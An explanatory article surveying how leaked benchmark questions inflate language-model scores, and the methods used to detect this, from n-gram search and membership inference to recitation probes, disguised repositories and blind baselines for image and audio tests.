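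Those experiments all planted the real answers. Spiesberger and colleagues planted paraphrases, and got a result that seems to clash with the one on MATH. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples (fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training) and replaced 500 of them with paraphrases of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Three models of 7–9 billion parameters then scored 10–11 points higher on the *other* half of MuSR, which had not been paraphrased. A likely explanation is that these models could already reason and learned how to solve one kind of puzzle, while Schaeffer's models, with at most 344 million parameters, could only repeat memorized answers. The gain may overstate the effect of real contamination, because the researchers based the share of paraphrases on how common duplicates of MBPP are. MBPP consists of basic Python exercises, which are far more common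 than MuSR's puzzles, and those puzzles don't occur in the Olmo data that the researchers searched. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the uncontaminated version used for comparison got worse during training.

Deliberately tuning a model on test answers can raise its scores with relatively little training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on three copies of six benchmarks mixed with 10,000 clean examples. The model's average score was 53.3%, against 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples and no test questions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 21.7% to 40%. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, but it required many times more training.

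Evidence from full-scale models is rougher. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports running one late stage of training twice, with and without the test material found in the training data. Scores on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP, were clearly higher with the test material. Scores on others didn't change, including those on a set of programming problems that the model could hardly solve in either case. The comparison somewhat overstates leakage, because the filter used to remove test material also removed benchmarks' official practice questions, which developers may legitimately use.

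*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests whether four public models can reproduce benchmark items from memory. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an old coding test, along with reference solutions that were not in the prompt. Counting every item it reproduced this way as wrong lowered its average across 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost less than 1.5 points each. The correction is harsh, because the model could surely have solved some of those problems unaided.

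### Does later training erase the gain?

Models often lose the advantage from test questions seen early in training if the later training is long and clean. When Bordt and colleagues planted questions only in an early stretch of training, then continued with five times the standard amount of fresh data, even questions seen 144 times lost their advantage. They also planted four copies of several benchmarks in a half-trained OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Olmo team. Accuracy rose by 17 points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training, leaving about two points. Commercial models train on far more data than the standard amount, so a stray copy of a test early in training may well have no effect on the final score. A test copied widely across the web is more likely to have a lasting effect, because it keeps appearing in the training data, and repetition throughout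 training had the most lasting effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found strong forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still detectable at the end of training.

The score gain from leaked test questions can disappear during training and return later. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) tested four models of up to 4 billion parameters, adding five copies of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MBPP near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models had almost no lead over clean ones. Both groups then received the same further training, with no test questions in it, and a lead of 2–4 points reappeared in nearly every case. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the contaminated models led only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they were also somewhat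 ahead on similar tests that hadn't leaked, so part of their gain was real skill. The error margins don't account for random variation between training runs, so a two-point lead in any one pair of models could be chance, but leads in nearly all the pairs are better evidence.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a related study of an open model, found that about nine tenths of the raw statistical trace of earlier documents remained after a full course of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A trace is not the same as a higher score, but this suggests that these stages remove little of what came before. Because they come last, there is also little clean training afterward to remove test material that enters through practice environments or synthetic exercises, which are the most worrying routes for agents.

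### Freshly written twins

These experiments don't measure how much contamination has helped a particular commercial model. To estimate that, researchers can write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether the model does worse. In the best-known example, GSM1k (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K. Some families of models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests.

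MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, is a recent version for agents. It changes a requirement or the starting code in 89 of the original DeepSWE coding tasks, then updates the reference solution and tests to match. One small change is to require lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a rerun of the comparison, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68%.

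A twin test isolates contamination only if the two versions of a task are equally hard. Adding a requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, and an unusual requirement is easier to miss than a conventional one. Part of the 13- and 16-point drops could therefore have occurred in a model that had never seen DeepSWE. Scores from people, or from a model that predates DeepSWE, would show how much. Without those scores, the result is consistent with memorized tasks, heavy practice on similar tasks, or carelessness about instructions, which would be a real weakness but not contamination.

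### Older tasks against newer ones

Comparing scores by task date avoids the need to write twin tasks. If a model does well on tasks published before its training cutoff and worse on later ones, memorization is an obvious possible explanation. LiveCodeBench makes this comparison with dated problems from programming contests, while SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live use GitHub issues. By June 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) listed 860 tasks in monthly batches. The leaderboard marks in red any result that includes tasks older than the model's release (SWE-rebench, 2026).

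On SWE-rebench's February 2026 batch, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, while the top score on SWE-bench Verified that month was 80.9%. Contamination may not explain the 15-point difference, because the tasks, harnesses and models all differ, and such differences can change scores a lot. Kimi K2.5's SWE-rebench score rose from 37.9% on the January tasks to 58.5% on the February ones. Contamination is a poor explanation for that rise, because the February tasks were newer. Between the two batches, the organisers had lifted a limit of 80 steps per task and begun telling agents the names of some functions that the tests call. The February batch also had only 57 tasks, so the chance selection of tasks could shift a score of 60% by six or seven points.

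Broken tasks can also make an older benchmark look easier than a new one, if people have fixed the faults in the older set but not yet found those in the new one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that frontier models solve about 99% of that benchmark's 642 tasks after repairs to the instructions and tests.

Even when tasks are flawless and equally difficult, a drop in scores on those dated after a model's training cutoff is weak evidence of leakage. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models forecasting questions whose outcomes all became known after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five did better on the earlier questions, by enough to fail the usual contamination check. Models know most about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes less useful for predicting later events. They prove that scores and dates alone can't separate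 this effect from leakage, no matter how many questions are added.

Their solution is to bring in a second model as a control, with a cutoff that doesn't fall at the date in question:

leakage at the cutoff = (target − control, on older tasks) − (target − control, on newer tasks)

Suppose the target's score drops from 60% to 45% at its cutoff, while a control trained on data from well after both sets drops from 70% to 61% on the same tasks. The newer tasks are evidently about nine points harder, and memory might explain the other six points of the target's drop. Applied to LiveCodeBench with later models as controls, this method found a jump of 9 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at each model's own cutoff, and no significant jump at the other dates tested. That is good evidence of contamination, though in models from 2024. The method fails if the passage of time affects the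 control differently. In one of the forecasting comparisons, using the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control produced apparent leakage that did not appear with a better-matched control.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues tested LiveCodeBench another way, by having a model rewrite the problem statements so that the same solutions still worked. The drop in scores after the cutoff then largely disappeared for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer problems had simply been harder, the drop should have remained after the rewording, so the two methods agree about GPT-4o. The result also means that a benchmark with reworded questions can show no drop even if its sources were in the training data.

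The broadest comparison for coding agents is *BenchChecker* (2026), which covers 159 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. It estimates which tasks each model has probably seen, and finds that closed models score significantly lower on the rest. Contamination would produce such a gap, but the tasks a model is least likely to have seen may also involve the code that people discuss least, and those tasks could be harder for an agent even without contamination.

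### Markers, passwords and licences

Benchmark builders have tried to keep test material out of training data by putting a *canary string*, a unique marker that is usually a long random code, in every test file. As *BetterBench* (2024) explains, developers can search their training data for the marker and drop the files that contain it, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. The main weakness, according to *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), is that the developer has to cooperate. The marker also gets lost whenever someone copies a question without it, and the Django repository never had one. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, carried a canary string, yet Jacovi and colleagues note that by 2023 OpenAI had found the benchmark too compromised to use.

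When a model reproduces a benchmark's marker, what that proves depends on where the builders put the marker. *AgentFairBench* (2026) has the same marker in its public repository and on every item of its private test set. The idea is that if a model produces the marker and its developers never had access to the repository, it must have seen the private items. But copies of public repositories spread, so developers can hardly be sure they never had access. Using a different marker in each place would show which one the model's training data came from.

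Encryption requires less of developers. Jacovi and colleagues recommend uploading test files in a password-protected archive with the password next to it, so that people can open the test but crawlers collect only unreadable data. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack archives automatically. They also recommend a "no derivatives" licence, which forbids people to republish the test in altered form, including unencrypted. They acknowledge that these measures protect only against accidents. The measures also work only if the questions and answers weren't already online, so they wouldn't have protected SWE-bench.

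Copyleft licences are the one defence aimed at the source material. They let anyone use and change a program as long as derived versions carry the same licence, and a company may keep such code out of its training data to avoid a legal dispute. Deng and colleagues built the public part of SWE-bench Pro from copyleft projects and called the benchmark "contamination-resistant". But a licence doesn't stop a crawler from collecting the code, and outsiders can't see whether companies exclude it from training. OpenAI found signs of memorization when it audited the benchmark, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

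## How can one tell whether a model has memorised a test?

How well someone can check for memorization depends on their access to the model and its training data. A developer can search its own training data for the test. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see the probability it assigns to each word of a text, but customers of a commercial model often see only its answers. Every method also requires an estimate of how a model that wasn't trained on the test would behave, and most mistakes come from getting that estimate wrong.

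### Searching the training data

The usual check is to split each test question into overlapping runs of words, called *n-grams*, and search for them in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) describes several rules for how much overlap counts as contamination. GPT-3's developers counted a question as contaminated if a single run of 13 words matched, while the developers of PaLM, a Google model, used runs of eight words and required 70% of them to match.

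A little rewording gets past either rule. A 50-word question contains 38 runs of 13 words, and replacing every thirteenth word, three words in all, breaks every run. The same question contains 43 runs of eight words. Replacing two words that are far enough apart breaks 16 of those and leaves 27, or 63%, which is under the limit. A real paraphrase or a translation changes far more, which is why the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed so few of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data.

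Searching for shorter runs catches more paraphrases but also more innocent matches. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia. Any model trained on Wikipedia will match the passages, even if it never saw the questions. The username bug has the same problem. The corrected line is in every current copy of Django, so finding it in the training data doesn't reveal whether the issue was there too. (A search for words can't find copied images at all.)

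Someone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can try training a copy of it to reproduce a suspect text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes giving the copy the text's opening and rewarding it for getting close to the real continuation. The premise is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model has already learned, so a model originally trained on the text should get closer. But the reward also gives the copy information about the text, so the result means little without a comparison with similar texts that can't have been in the original training data.

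### The least likely words

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and training on a text raises the probabilities of that text's tokens. *Membership inference* means using such traces to judge whether a text was in the training data. The best-known method is Min-K% Prob, from Shi and colleagues. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their score is therefore the average log-probability of the least likely *k*% of tokens:

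Min-K% Prob = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

The sum includes only those least likely tokens, and *E* is the number of them. Shi and colleagues found that *k* = 20 worked best.

The invented sentence "On Tuesday the ferry to Oban carried nine wet goats" has ten words, each treated here as one token. With *k* = 20, the score is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities of the two least likely words. A model that has never seen the sentence might give "wet" a probability of 0.002, "goats" 0.0005 and every other word at least 0.01. The logarithms of the two lowest are −6.2 and −7.6, so the score is −6.9. A model that has memorized the sentence would give "wet" and "goats" much higher probabilities. Its two least likely words might be "On", at 0.04, and "Tuesday", at 0.01, because there is little or no preceding text to identify the sentence. The score rises to −3.9,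 and a cutoff of, say, −5 would separate the two models. Averaging over all ten words would blur the difference, since both models give words such as "to" a high probability.

In practice, nobody has two copies of the same model, one trained on the sentence and one not. The tester has one model and many sentences, some of which are more predictable than others. A cliché can therefore score high even if it was never in the training data, while a text full of rare names can score low despite being in it.

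Researchers usually rate such detectors by their *AUC*, the probability that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Shi and colleagues collected 394 Wikipedia pages about older events, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 about events from 2023 onward, which they could not have seen. Across five models, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, which means it ranked more than a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round. The plain average over all tokens had an AUC of 0.67. Detection worked better on longer texts and larger models.

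### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues compare different orders of the same text rather than different texts. Most benchmarks are published as a file of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should assign that order no higher probability than any other, but a model that has trained on the file may assign the published order a higher probability, because it has learned which question follows which.

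The simplest version of the test joins the questions in their published order, adds up the log-probabilities, and does the same for many random orders. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file:

*p* = (number of shuffled orders the model finds more likely + 1) / (number of shuffled orders + 1)

If 2 of 99 shuffled orders beat the published one, *p* is 3/100, or 0.03. With 99 shuffles, *p* cannot fall below 0.01, so very strong evidence would require a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a standard *t*-test to check whether the average difference across groups is above zero.

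They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text containing ten test sets, then tried this on it. Seven of the sets appeared 10 to 100 times each, and *p* was below one in ten billion for all seven. The other three appeared once each, and the method detected none of them. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues applied the test to five public models and eight benchmarks, and nearly all the results were unremarkable. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. With about forty comparisons, a result that low would turn up by chance about 4% of the time, and they treat it as borderline. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) describes running the test on open models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, to find out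 at which stage a benchmark entered the training data.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is arbitrary. It fails if the questions are numbered or if duplicates are placed side by side. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files in MMLU, a large exam benchmark, had a non-arbitrary order. As a check, they ran the test on a model trained only on biomedical papers, which should show no preference for the published order. They advise benchmark builders to shuffle their questions before publication and to announce that they have done so.

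The bigger weakness is that the test detects only training on the benchmark file with its questions in their original order. It misses contamination if a developer shuffles the questions before training or a crawler collects them one at a time. SWE-bench would most likely leak through separate GitHub pages and the repositories themselves, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that a model hadn't seen its questions.

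### Memory or publication date?

Critics of membership inference argue that many of its successes have nothing to do with memorization. In the Wikipedia test, every page from outside the training data was also newer. Pages about 2023 mention people, products and events that no earlier text mentions, so an older model would predict their words less well even if it had memorized nothing. Shi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.88 for finding copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data, but that figure comes from comparing 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized with 50 first published in 2023, two groups that differ in both age and fame.

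A fair test of methods for detecting training data uses texts from the same source and period, only some of which were in the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues ran this test in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that the standard methods barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed earlier successes largely to differences in date or subject between the texts that were in the training data and those that were not. A large model is typically trained on most of its text only once or a few times, which leaves a faint trace.

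Benchmark questions may leave a stronger trace in a model than ordinary web pages. Shi and colleagues added 200 questions from each of four benchmarks to a small training set and held out another 200 from each. Min-K% Prob told the two groups apart fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.86. The result depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). At a tenth of the rate, the average AUC fell to 0.64.

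The detectors may also be too simple. A stronger method, LiRA, compares the suspect model with reference models trained on similar data, which corrects for texts that any model would predict well. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues scaled it up in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). It beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Few outsiders could also afford to train the reference models.

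Weak evidence about single questions can add up over a whole benchmark. A detector with an AUC of 0.57 is nearly useless for judging one question. But with 500 suspect questions and 500 comparable unseen ones, random guessing would rarely score above 0.54, so 0.57 would be good evidence that some of the benchmark leaked. Comparable unseen questions are hard to find. Benchmark builders could provide them by holding back a random part of each test, but this works only if they do it before publication.

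### After reinforcement learning

Most of these methods look for text on which a model is unusually confident. But reinforcement learning, which is now used to train nearly all leading models, makes models more confident in general.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tests how further training affects ten detectors. The researchers split six reasoning benchmarks at random, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one half along with clean data, and used the detectors to try to tell the halves apart. Three simple detectors, including Min-K%, had an average AUC of 0.73, and LiRA had 0.89. After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems, the simple detectors fell to 0.58 and LiRA to 0.80. With more of the same training, the simple detectors fell close to chance (0.5).

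Reinforcement learning hid the contamination, but the model still benefited from having seen the questions. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 8.8 points higher than a model fine-tuned only on clean data, and it still led by 5 points after both models had gone through it. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination, so extra training in general can't explain why reinforcement learning did.

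The paper traces the effect to *clipping*, a common safeguard that limits how much one unusual answer can change the model. On questions the model hasn't seen, more of its correct answers are unusual. Clipping limits their influence, so the model learns mainly from its typical correct answers and becomes nearly as confident on unseen questions as on seen ones. When the researchers removed clipping, the AUC of one simple detector stayed at about 0.73, compared with 0.61 when clipping was on. Clipping is standard in several popular training methods, so a developer could cause this effect without intending to.

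Contamination at the end of training was even harder to find. The researchers fine-tuned finished reasoning models on half of each benchmark, including worked reasoning. One 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but even LiRA averaged an AUC of only 0.59 across the models tested. The models had become more confident on both the half used for fine-tuning and the half left out, presumably because they had learned how to solve that kind of problem as well as particular answers. Detection was also harder because the detectors had to use the models' own answers rather than the reasoning texts used in training.

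Test questions can also appear in the data used for reinforcement learning. This stage doesn't train the model to copy a written solution, so it doesn't directly make that solution more probable. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately added questions to this data for two 7-billion-parameter models. Min-K%, which relies on token probabilities, had average AUCs of 0.49 and 0.42, no better than guessing.

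The Self-Critique method prompts the model to solve a problem, shows it that solution and asks for a different one. It measures the model's *entropy*, or how uncertain the model is about what comes next, at each token. If entropy rises and falls in a similar pattern in both solutions, the model seems stuck on one rewarded path, and the method flags the problem. Its AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64 are an improvement, but two of the four tests used AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. With 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, random guessing would produce an AUC above 0.6 about one time in six.

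Looking inside the model may not help much. In a case study in *From Representation to Readout* (2026), 64 planted questions made up 10% of the prompts used for reinforcement learning. They left a far weaker trace than when the model was fine-tuned on them instead. *LaRA* (2026) uses activity in each of a model's layers to detect contamination from reinforcement learning, but it compares problems from each model's training set with problems from AIME 2026, so any difference could again be due to date or difficulty.

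### Asking for the answer

A tester who cannot see a model's probabilities can still measure how much its answers vary. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question many times and count the edits needed to turn each answer into the one most like it. They then average the *k* smallest counts. A low average means the model keeps giving nearly the same answer, which they found to be more common for questions used in its reinforcement learning. But Tao and colleagues point out that this training can also make a model's answers vary less on questions that were not in its training data.

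A more direct method is to ask the model to recite the test. The simplest version is to ask for the benchmark's canary string. In February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's number, description, reference solution and tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns to draw out details. A judging model rated how much new information appeared after each turn. Because GPT-5 might give the answer away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

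The most convincing of those examples is Gemini's answer to the username bug. Given only the task number, django-11099, Gemini produced the right file, the right line numbers and the change from `$` to `\Z` in both validators. It also kept `^` as the start marker, as Django's programmers did, although the issue had suggested `\A`. Gemini is very unlikely to have guessed all of that.

GPT-5.2 had more help with another Django task, because the prompt included part of the issue's title, which says that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. The model named the right file and function and wrote the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the real fix puts the check after a step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put it before that step, so some valid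 logins would fail. The model may have remembered part of the fix and guessed the rest.

Claude's example comes from Astropy, an astronomy library. Claude quoted a two-line comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix deletes those lines, so they were already in the public repository before the fix. The quotation is good evidence that Claude had memorized some of Astropy's code, but it doesn't show that Claude had seen the fix.

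OpenAI published examples but no overall rates. It also probed SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete reference solution. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for SWE-bench Verified. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether its replies contained details not yet revealed. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes naming the right file or function, which a good programmer can sometimes guess. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled part of the actual patch or tests. Repeating the procedure on tasks too new for the models to have seen would show how much of this is guessing.

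### Finding the file without looking

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) compared how ten models from 2024 and 2025 performed on SWE-bench tasks and on similar tasks from outside the benchmark. Each model was given the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and had to say which file needed changing without seeing the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On 245 tasks from seven popular Python projects outside the benchmark, including NumPy and PyTorch, the best models did so for only a little over half.

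In 27% of the Verified tasks, the issue gives the answer away by mentioning a file path or an import statement. Leaving out these tasks lowered o3's score only to 70%, and the gap between the benchmark and other projects remained.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized both particular tasks and the benchmark's repositories, but their results support the first claim better than the second. They also tested 217 mostly newer issues from the same repositories. On these, o3 scored 59%, not far above its roughly 55% on outside projects, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than it did on the outside projects. If the models knew these repositories especially well, that should have helped them with the newer issues too.

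Even the first claim has another possible explanation. OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly because their descriptions were clear, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess. o3's score of 69% on full SWE-bench tasks outside Verified fits either explanation. File names can also be predictable. Anyone who knows how Django arranges its code would look for a username validator in a file called `validators.py`.

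In another test, whose results are harder to explain without memorisation, the researchers gave the models the lines of code just before each change and asked for the continuation. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini, the lowest scorer, did so in 11.7%. Some of those sections may be short enough to guess. In a related test, the models had to rewrite whole functions that the researchers had removed from a file. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in a model's output matched the real code on Verified tasks, compared with at most 18% on the newer issues from the same repositories.

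### Remembering an answer and using it

A model's ability to recite an answer doesn't show that it needed the answer to solve the task. Gemini could recite the username fix, but it could probably also have written it from scratch, because the issue explains the bug and suggests how to fix it. An agent working on the task may also work out the fix as it would in unfamiliar code, since the task doesn't ask it to recall anything.

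A transcript sometimes shows a model using memorised information. One Django task has tests that require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that a setting of that name had been added around Django 4.1. The task was one of 31 that the model had solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. The information apparently came from Django's release notes, so a search for the patch alone would have missed the leak.

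To measure how much agents rely on memory, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated between the old and new names as the agent worked. The researchers ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

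| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini lost the most points, possibly because its scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the issues alone made almost no difference, but new names lowered the other three models' scores by 6–7 points. The agents spent most of their extra work finding their way around the disguised repositories. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times.

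New names could also make the code harder for anyone to follow, because "ledger" is a misleading name for a database query. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the new names alone didn't make the tasks harder, but chance could have hidden an effect. The disguise reduced the model's successes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, which here would be only four or five tasks. Even if the control is right, the experiment measures reliance on familiar code, which is only partly memory of the solutions.

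A model that fails to recite a test may still score higher because it was trained on it. Its developer could have trained it to refuse requests to recite tests, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. On a multiple-choice test, a model can favour the right option without being able to write out the question. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a test also raised models' scores, even though it gave them no exact wording to recite.

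The statistical tests can also miss contamination. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four copies of each question were enough to raise scores, but the ordering test would not have detected them because they were scattered through the training data.

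## What changes when the test contains images, video or audio?

When a test contains images, the tester can remove them and score the model again, a check that a text-only test doesn't allow. The score without the images is the *blind baseline*. If it is close to the normal score, the model is getting most of its answers from somewhere other than the images.

### Answering without looking

Some questions in image tests can be answered without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) quotes two from popular tests: "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" and "What is the capital of Nebraska?" In other cases the answer options help. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an MMMU question about a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium, which asks for the five stages in order. Llama 3, a text-only model, replied that it couldn't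 see the image, but picked the only option that listed the stages in their usual sequence.

A model may also have memorized the answer, either from text or from training on images. Developers usually build a multimodal model by taking a finished language model and training it further on images with text. This makes it possible to compare three scores: the text-only base model's, the multimodal model's without the image, and the multimodal model's with it. The 2024 paper defines two measures:

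multi-modal gain = score with images − score without images

multi-modal leakage = score without images − base model's score (or zero, if that is negative)

On MMMU, where guessing gets 22.1%, it reports these scores:

| Model (and its text-only base) | Base model | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 Turbo) | 41.2% | 45.1% | 53.6% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 (InternLM2-7B) | 32.8% | 34.2% | 41.7% |
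| Sphinx-X-MoE (Mixtral-8x7B) | 25.7% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The images added 8.5 points to GPT-4V's score but only 1.2 to Sphinx's. Without images, Sphinx beat its base model by 17.9 points. The paper attributes gaps like this to test questions in the multimodal training data.

That probably overstates the problem with Sphinx. Text-only models often refuse to answer questions about images they can't see, and the grader counts a refusal as wrong. When the researchers put two solved examples in the prompt, which makes refusals rarer, Mixtral's score rose from 25.7% to 35.1%, cutting Sphinx's lead to 8.5 points. Some of the remaining lead could come from legitimate learning, since multimodal training also teaches facts and answer formats. The measure also misses any test questions in the base model's own training data, because those raise both scores.

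Refusals also affect blind baselines for audio. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish speech benchmark, reports that a small text-only Qwen model scored 41% without hearing anything, compared with 23% for guessing. Two Gemma models scored close to chance, but they refused 53% and 32% of the questions. When a model refuses that many questions, its low score is weak evidence that the test requires listening.

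### Two attempts to remove the shortcuts

The 2024 paper's remedy was a new benchmark, MMStar. Its builders took 22,401 questions from six existing tests and gave eight language models only the text. At least six of the eight correctly answered 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The builders dropped every question that more than two models answered correctly, which left 11,607, and three experts chose 1,500 of those that seemed to need the image. Text-only models scored about as well as chance on the final set, which was partly guaranteed because some of them had been used for the filtering. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with images.

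Yue and colleagues made three changes to MMMU to create MMMU-Pro. They had four language models try each question ten times without the image, and removed questions that at least three of the models usually got right. They raised the number of options from four to ten. They also made a second copy of each question as a screenshot or photo, so the model has to read the question from the picture. MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions, and its overall score is the average of the scores on the ten-option and screenshot versions.

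Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU, 64.7% after questions that text-only models could answer were removed, 54.0% with ten options instead of four, and 49.7% when the questions were shown as screenshots. The extra options caused the largest drop, 10.7 points, partly because they make lucky guesses rarer. If GPT-4o had either known each answer or guessed at random, going from four options to ten would have lowered its score by about 7 points. The new wrong options were presumably also more tempting than the old ones.

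The screenshots are a weaker safeguard than they appear. A model that can read the text in the image can use the same clues in its wording as before, and GPT-4o could transcribe the text with 92% accuracy. The format also makes a blind baseline harder to run, because removing the image would remove the question too. A tester would have to blank out only the diagram.

### Models that describe missing images

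The MMMU-Pro filter relied on text-only models from 2024, and newer models get past it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested three of them on its 1,730 questions in the four-option format:

| Model | With images | Without images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |

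One study tested four models on six benchmarks and found that, without the images, they kept on average 70–80% of their normal scores. This ratio includes points from lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its normal MMMU-Pro score, but random guessing would have earned a third of its normal score. Of the points it normally scored above chance, it kept about 45%. That is still a lot for a test whose builders had removed questions that didn't need the image.

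Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a number for a Texas license plate. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. A benchmark run can therefore produce a believable score even if a fault in the evaluator's software drops the images.

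To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark builders often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the image was removed without comment, scoring lower in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and higher in only 5. Asadi and colleagues think that a model that assumes an image is there uses hidden patterns that it ignores when guessing. The experiment doesn't establish this, since the instruction to guess could lower scores for other reasons, but it does suggest that the usual check misses some questions that don't require the image.

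The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 practice questions from ReXVQA, a test on chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model learned which answers tend to go with which wording. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average. Its base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test.

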